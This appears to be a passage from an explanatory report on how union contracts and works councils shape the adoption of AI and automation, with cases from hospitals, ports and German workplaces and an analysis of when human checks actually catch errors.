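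Nurses at Allegheny General Hospital in Pittsburgh won limits on AI in a new contract in autumn 2026, according to the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *Pittsburgh nurses win AI guiderails as use of the technology soars* (2026). The wording of such limits determines whether they protect nurses' jobs or only their judgement, as Montefiore's nurses found.

Fear of replacement was the main concern only at Montefiore, where 12 nurses were about to lose their jobs. The right to overrule AI was no use to them once the hospital had eliminated the posts in which they could exercise it. If Montefiore had moved all 12 to equally good jobs, they would have lost much less, but the complaint that no nurse checked the final review would have remained.

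Nurses' public statements are an imperfect guide to their motives. Unions, like employers, choose how to describe AI, and a warning about missed heart attacks will win more sympathy than one about lost jobs. Most voters in the AFL-CIO's poll wanted human oversight of AI, so nurses have good reason to stress patient safety even when they are also worried about their jobs, though that doesn't make their warnings false.

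| | Montefiore, 2026 | Kaiser, 2024–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Employers' frame | Nonclinical software that helps with paperwork | Tools that empower staff and complement clinical judgement |
| Workers' belief | At first, help with a backlog; later, AI that had taken their jobs | Mixed: some feared for their jobs, others already used AI, and many worried about monitoring and judgement |
| Displacement | 12 posts eliminated; AI's share disputed | Six posts lost from one triage team, partly to automation; no overall count |
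| Leverage | Strong when about 15,000 nurses struck together, weak for 12 desk workers after the contract was signed | Large unions that can strike for weeks, though the main strikes were over pay |
| Terms | A duty to meet if AI reduces staffing, and protection for clinical judgement | For the Alliance, an older guarantee against layoffs and a joint task force without enforceable limits on AI |
| Pace | Tool in use soon after the strike; posts gone between July and September | AI already in use; no evidence yet that the 2025 agreement has slowed it |

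## How negotiated terms affect the pace of deployment and human oversight

Montefiore's AI clause required the hospital to meet with its nurses' union, but the hospital still eliminated 12 posts. The New York printers' veto helped delay computer typesetting for up to nine years. Contract terms can slow a technology by reducing what the employer saves or by adding steps before the employer can use it. Only some of these terms enable a person to catch the machine's mistakes.

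### Seven kinds of terms

| Term | What it slows | What the employer can still do | Who can enforce it | How the employer can avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | Uses that save less than they cost, if the payment rises with use | Automate and cut jobs | The union | Send work where no payment applies |
| Attrition guarantee | The saving in wages, more than the machine | Automate at once and leave posts empty as people go | The union | Encourage staff to leave, or let the guarantee expire |
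| Minimum staffing | Tools whose main benefit is a smaller staff | Use tools that improve quality or output | The union | Cut jobs that the minimum doesn't cover |
| Jurisdiction | Tools that let outsiders do members' work | Install any machine that members operate | The union | Move the work, or give it to managers and hope nobody can prove it |
| Individual consent | Uses of one person's voice, image or data | Use another person's, or a synthetic substitute | The person, usually with the union's help | Ask when refusing could cost the person the job |
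| Notice and bargaining | The start date | Go ahead after the talks, unless the contract requires agreement | The union or works council | Deny that the tool is AI, or call it a trial |
| Human final decision | Full automation of that decision | Let AI do all the work that leads up to it | The union, and sometimes a regulator | Give the person too little time to disagree |

How much a payment to workers slows a technology depends on whether the payment rises with use. Suppose a person does a task for $10 and an AI system does it for $6. With a royalty of $3 per task, the AI still saves the employer $1, but a royalty of $5 makes the person cheaper. A lump sum doesn't affect that comparison once the employer has agreed to pay it. If the AI's cost later falls to $1, even the $5 royalty no longer protects the job, though it still gives workers part of the gain.

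An attrition guarantee delays the employer's savings. Suppose software can do the work of 20 people who each earn $80,000 a year, and they leave at an even pace over four years. An employer that could lay off all 20 at once would save $6.4 million in wages over that time. Under the guarantee, it would save half as much, and the guarantee would cost it nothing after that. The smaller savings might not justify buying an expensive machine that wears out in four years. But an employer that rents AI by the month can add it as people leave, so the guarantee may hardly slow AI adoption. The 1974 printers' contract worked in a similar way, since it let publishers automate at once.

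Minimum staffing rules remove the savings in wages for as long as they last, but jurisdiction rules don't, as the Linotype showed. A few port operators interviewed for *U.S. Ports Have Adopted Some Automation Technologies and Report Varied Effects* (2024), by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, said that both kinds of rules can reduce the benefits of automation. A few still saw a benefit in automating some processes while keeping the same workers.

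Small differences in wording matter most for notice and bargaining. New Labor Forum reports that management at the Financial Times wanted to give journalists only a right to discuss new technology, but the journalists held out for and won a right to bargain over its effects. Exceptions can also weaken a strong right. The 2023 actors' contract requires consent for digital replicas, but not when a studio uses one for comment, criticism, scholarship, satire or parody. A contract can also leave a technology out. The Teamsters' contract with the delivery company UPS, for example, does not bar self-driving vehicles.

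A promise that a human will make the final decision is hard to enforce. The NewsGuild, a journalists' union, demands that AI not write and publish original work without human oversight, according to the Roosevelt Institute's *A Call for Proactive, Worker-Powered AI Governance* (2026). A publisher could satisfy that wording by having one editor approve 240 AI-written articles in an eight-hour day, at two minutes each.

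In Germany, works councils enforce many such terms. These are committees elected by a workplace's employees, with legal rights over matters such as monitoring and dismissals. A works agreement binds the employer and takes months to end, according to the CHRO Association, a group for human resources executives. But employers can get around works councils too. *AI-Augmented Human Resource Management?* (2026), which draws on interviews at German companies, describes how some personnel functions end up outside local councils' jurisdiction.

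Automation can prevent employees from forming a works council. Simmons & Simmons' *No works council election for app/AI organisations* reports that three German regional courts ruled that employees cannot validly elect a works council without human management on site. The cases involved workplaces where an app assigns jobs and plans shifts. An employer that replaces the local manager with software may therefore also remove the body that could have negotiated over the change.

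### What US union members report

Most US union members don't know of a contract term covering software that monitors or manages them. YouGov surveyed 1,634 union members in January and February 2025 for Equitable Growth's *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance* (2026). About 38% said their contract had at least one provision on such software, 42% didn't know, and the remaining 20% or so said it had none.

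The most common provision, reported by 23% of members, requires employers to notify workers before introducing the software. About 18% reported a right to an explanation of how the employer will use their data. The least common provision in the detailed results was a right to correct the data, at 12%, though the summary of findings lists a right of access as the least common. Notice may be the most common because it burdens employers the least.

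Of members with contracts from 2021 or earlier, 51% reported at least one of these provisions, compared with 36% of those with contracts from 2024 or 2025. We would expect the opposite if unions had been adding provisions as the software spread. Members whose union had prepared to strike were about 7 percentage points more likely to report one. This fits the idea that unions with more leverage win stronger terms, although unions that prepare to strike probably differ in other ways too.

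The survey measures what members think is in their contracts, which may differ from the text. It also leaves out AI that does workers' tasks without monitoring or managing them. Members who reported a provision were more likely to say they had meaningful input into technology at work, but the correlation does not show that the provisions caused this, and Equitable Growth leaves their effects to future research.

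### Whether representation slows adoption

Economists have long had reason to expect strong worker representation to discourage investment, because of a problem they call hold-up. Suppose an employer spends $1 million on a machine that will earn $1.6 million. Once it has spent the money, its workers can threaten to strike unless they get half the earnings. That would leave the employer with $800,000, a loss of $200,000, so an employer that expects this won't buy the machine. Consultation can also take so long that the opportunity to invest passes.

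But representation could also speed adoption. If it raises wages, a machine that replaces labor saves the employer more money. Representatives can also negotiate training, and workers with some job security may share what they know about the job more freely.

The best European evidence doesn't suggest that worker representation generally slows the adoption of technology. *Advanced Technologies and Worker Voice* (Belloc, Burdin and Landini, 2023) used a 2019 survey to compare more than 20,000 workplaces across the European Union, about a quarter of which had a union, works council or similar body. After adjustment for size, industry, country and other differences, workplaces with such a body were 1.4 percentage points more likely to use robots and 3.8 points more likely to use digital tools that analyse data. Overall, about 7% of workplaces used robots and 45% used these data tools.

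Well-run firms might be more likely to have both representation and new technology, so Belloc and colleagues also compared firms just above and just below a legal size threshold. In Italy, workers have the right to set up a representative body in firms with more than 15 employees. Firms close to that threshold should otherwise be similar, although the researchers had to allow for other rules that apply at around the same size. Representation had no significant effect on robot purchases but raised purchases of advanced digital tools by 6 points. It was also associated with more training and had no detectable effect on employment.

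The Italian results changed with the statistical method, and they apply only to small firms. Still, they suggest that representatives may influence which technology a firm buys more than whether it buys any.

Evidence from Germany is mixed. Genz, Bellmann and Matthes (2019), in *Do German works councils counter or foster the implementation of digital technologies?*, found that workplaces with works councils had less digital technology than those without, except where many employees did physically demanding work, in which case they had more. Workers may well welcome machines that reduce physical strain, as some longshoremen welcomed forklifts.

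*Organized Labor Versus Robots?* (Findeisen, Dauth and Schlenker, 2025) studies German plants that installed their first robots between 2015 and 2018. Works councils raised production workers' chance of staying at the plant by about 4 percentage points. The effect appeared mainly where replacement workers were easy to find, since employers kept their staff with or without a works council where replacements were scarce.

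Plants with works councils had about as many robots per worker as those without, but a larger share of their robots were large, fenced-off ones, which are usually more productive. The share of workers in training was about 5 percentage points higher in plants with councils before adoption and about 15 points higher during it. The lead in output per worker at plants with councils grew from about 12%, which could have been due to chance, to 30%.

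Findeisen and colleagues think works councils make firms take some of the harm to workers into account, so firms reject machines that would be only barely profitable. For example, a robot that costs $95,000 and saves $100,000 is no longer worth buying if the firm must also spend $20,000 on retraining, but one that saves $200,000 still is. This would explain how works councils could block some automation and still be associated with higher productivity. However, the robot comparisons cover only 187 plants, all of which had adopted robots, so they can't show how many other plants decided against robots because of a works council.

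The evidence on AI is thinner. *The Growing Use of AI in the Workplace* (Krzywdzinski and Wotschack, 2026) reports surveys of 385 German companies in 2024 and 440 in 2025. The share using AI in regular operations rose from 50% to 62%. Every company had a works council, so councils don't stop AI from spreading, but the surveys had no comparison group to show whether it would have spread faster without them.

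In 2025, 53% of works councils said they were involved in introducing new technology, but only 35% had a role in the planning stage, when companies make the main design decisions. Where management left them out, the two sides fought over how long AI trials could last, whether the council could bring in outside experts, and how the company would monitor performance and handle data. An employer could use a trial with no end date to introduce a system without reaching an agreement.

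Definitions cause problems in Germany, as they did at Montefiore. The share of works councils reporting disputes with management over what counts as AI rose from 22% to 28%. Krzywdzinski and Wotschack suggest one reason is that German law lets a council hire an outside expert on AI at the company's expense.

Companies and works councils are also negotiating more rules on AI. The number of companies with a specific AI agreement rose from four to 31, and among the 160 companies surveyed in both years it rose from two to 12. The share of works councils that reported high acceptance of AI among employees rose from 28% to 40%. The researchers point to employees' growing personal experience with AI to explain this increase, though agreements may also have helped.

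Better evidence may come from the Oxford Internet Institute's *Worker Voice and AI Adoption*, a study of German works councils and the kinds of AI that firms adopt. It runs until September 2028, and AI will have changed a great deal by then.

### What slower automation costs a port

If automated ports are much more productive, unions that delay them impose a large cost on everyone who buys imported goods. Nacht and Henry (2022), in a report published by Pacific coast port employers, argue that without automation, cargo will go elsewhere and take dock jobs with it. They found that containers moved through automated terminals in Los Angeles and Long Beach twice as fast, according to APM Research Lab. In a union-funded study, researchers replied that the automated terminals gained cargo by diverting it from other terminals and enlarging their own sites.

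Most broader reviews are less favourable to automation. The International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental body, concluded in 2021 that automated ports are generally no more productive than conventional ones, according to Hansa's *Case for port automation not entirely convincing* (2021). A port's organisation, location and size mattered more, according to Freight News. The Spanish research centre CENIT found that automation had tended to reduce productivity but could raise it in future, according to ECTRI's *New CENIT report on Automated Container Terminals*. Two dockworkers' organisations, which have an interest in the findings, commissioned a similar CENIT study, according to PortNews' *Automation?*.

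GAO looked for research published since 2018 and found too little to draw broad conclusions. Two terminal operators told GAO that their automated equipment was still slower than conventional equipment after several years. Others said automated equipment could stack containers more densely. Most of the people interviewed agreed that automating processes, such as checking trucks at the gate, had improved performance.

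A terminal can make more money while moving fewer containers an hour. In a 2017 survey, McKinsey, a consultancy, found that operating costs at automated ports had fallen by 15% to 35% while productivity had fallen by 7% to 15%. Port Economics, Management and Policy's *Container Terminal Automation* adds that early adopters had underestimated some benefits, including lower labour costs and fewer disruptions by workers. An employer may therefore buy a slower automated crane partly to reduce the risk of strikes. A union that blocks such a crane deprives the employer of savings but may do shippers little harm.

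These studies mostly describe older equipment, and better AI could make automated terminals faster. Unions are also not the only reason US ports have automated less than many foreign ones. According to GAO, foreign ports often handle more containers and move more of them directly from ship to ship, which is easier to automate. Some US operators also expected to need 10 to 20 years or more to recover the cost of automated equipment, which could be worn out by then.

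### Protecting a job and catching a mistake

Whether the rules unions win make AI safer, as unions often argue, depends on what the protected worker does. To catch errors, a person needs enough information and skill to recognise them, enough time to look, and the power to change the result. A staffing rule requires only that the employer keep someone on the payroll. For example, the extra worker that Atlantic ports must add for each semi-automated crane may repair the crane without ever reviewing where it puts a container.

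Some protected jobs also provide a check on the automation. At some ports, cameras and radio tags now read each truck's details at the gate, and a clerk verifies them. People can also take over when automation fails. A few port operators told GAO that rain or fog can obscure an automated crane's cameras in conditions where an operator in the cab could still see.

A human check is more useful when the machine makes more mistakes. Suppose 5,000 trucks pass through a gate each day and the cameras misread 50 of them, or 1%. A clerk who corrects 80% of the mistakes but wrongly changes one in 1,000 correct readings reduces the daily errors from 50 to about 15. If better cameras misread only five trucks, or 0.1%, the same clerk corrects four mistakes but adds about five, so the daily errors rise from five to about six. The job would still be worth just as much to the clerk, even though the check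 now makes the results slightly worse.

The port could still make the job useful by having the clerk review only the readings with the lowest confidence scores. A contract can fix the number of clerks and allow this, unless it also requires a clerk to approve every reading.

A human reviewer can also miss a lot, as many managers did in the "AI employee" experiment. A right to overrule AI is worth little if people rarely notice when they should use it, or if their employer penalises them for taking the time.

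There is little direct evidence that negotiated oversight reduces errors. The works-council studies above measured technology, jobs, training and productivity, but not how often AI made mistakes. In the German survey, 82% of managers whose companies had gained productivity from AI said they used the time saved to improve products and eliminate errors. These answers are self-reported, and the survey had no comparison group of companies without works councils.

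The evidence from hospitals is also mostly about opinions. The Roosevelt Institute reports that in a 2024 National Nurses United survey of more than 2,300 nurses, over 60% didn't trust their employers to put patient safety first when introducing AI. The nurses may be right, but the survey can't show whether patients do better where nurses have a contractual right to overrule the software. A hospital network could test this by introducing the same alert on every ward, giving nurses on a randomly chosen half of the wards protected time to check it, and comparing how many deteriorating patients each half missed.

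At ports, safety can be a reason to move workers away from machines. One terminal operator told GAO that it used to have two or three injuries a month but had none in the months after it adopted automated cranes. This is one operator's report over a short period, but heavy equipment can't injure someone who isn't near it. A rule that kept workers beside the cranes could therefore protect their jobs but leave some of them injured. Remote operation avoids that conflict because workers can supervise the cranes from an office.

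### The cost of delaying a useful tool

Employers' strongest objection is that negotiation delays tools that work. If a hospital alert would spare ten patients a month from serious harm, six months of talks would leave 60 more patients seriously harmed. The same delay would protect 60 patients if the alert instead harmed ten a month because staff relied on it and it missed cases. If nine tools in ten are helpful, delaying all of them does more harm than good unless the hospital uses the time to find the harmful one.

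A trial on a few hospital wards could reveal a problem sooner than negotiations would, but only if workers can report what goes wrong and management is willing to stop. Many German companies stopped using AI in at least one area after a trial. In the 2025 survey, 40 had dropped it in information technology and 21 in human resources. Krzywdzinski and Wotschack attribute such cases to expectations that were too high. Buying those systems quickly would have gained the companies very little.

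HR Leader responds similarly to executives who say that consultation slows innovation. It concedes that badly designed procedures do, but argues that buying a tool quickly doesn't mean benefiting from it quickly. *Bringing Worker Voice Into Generative AI*, which draws on more than 50 interviews and earlier research, argues that both organisations and workers benefit when workers help design and introduce technology. Caltrans, California's transport department, reports that successful cases of port automation had early engagement, retraining and enforceable terms for the transition. These accounts are encouraging, but the successful projects may also have had better managers or more money.

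Employers can shorten the delay by starting early. Covington's *Works Council Rights in AI Implementation Projects* (2026), a law firm's guide, advises companies in Germany to find out early whether they must involve the works council. A company that has already bought the software and trained its managers has more to lose when the council raises an objection.

Early talks don't solve the problem that AI improves faster than contracts change. Hollywood's 2026 contracts last four years, and a human check that makes sense for today's system may add more errors than it removes long before such a contract expires. Employers could reasonably ask for a right to renegotiate a check once the system's accuracy has improved, and unions could ask for the error records showing whether it had. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) proposes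 that employers and workers keep monitoring errors, workload, injuries and staffing after deployment. This would let them see whether a check was still catching mistakes, and bargain separately over the job of the person doing it.
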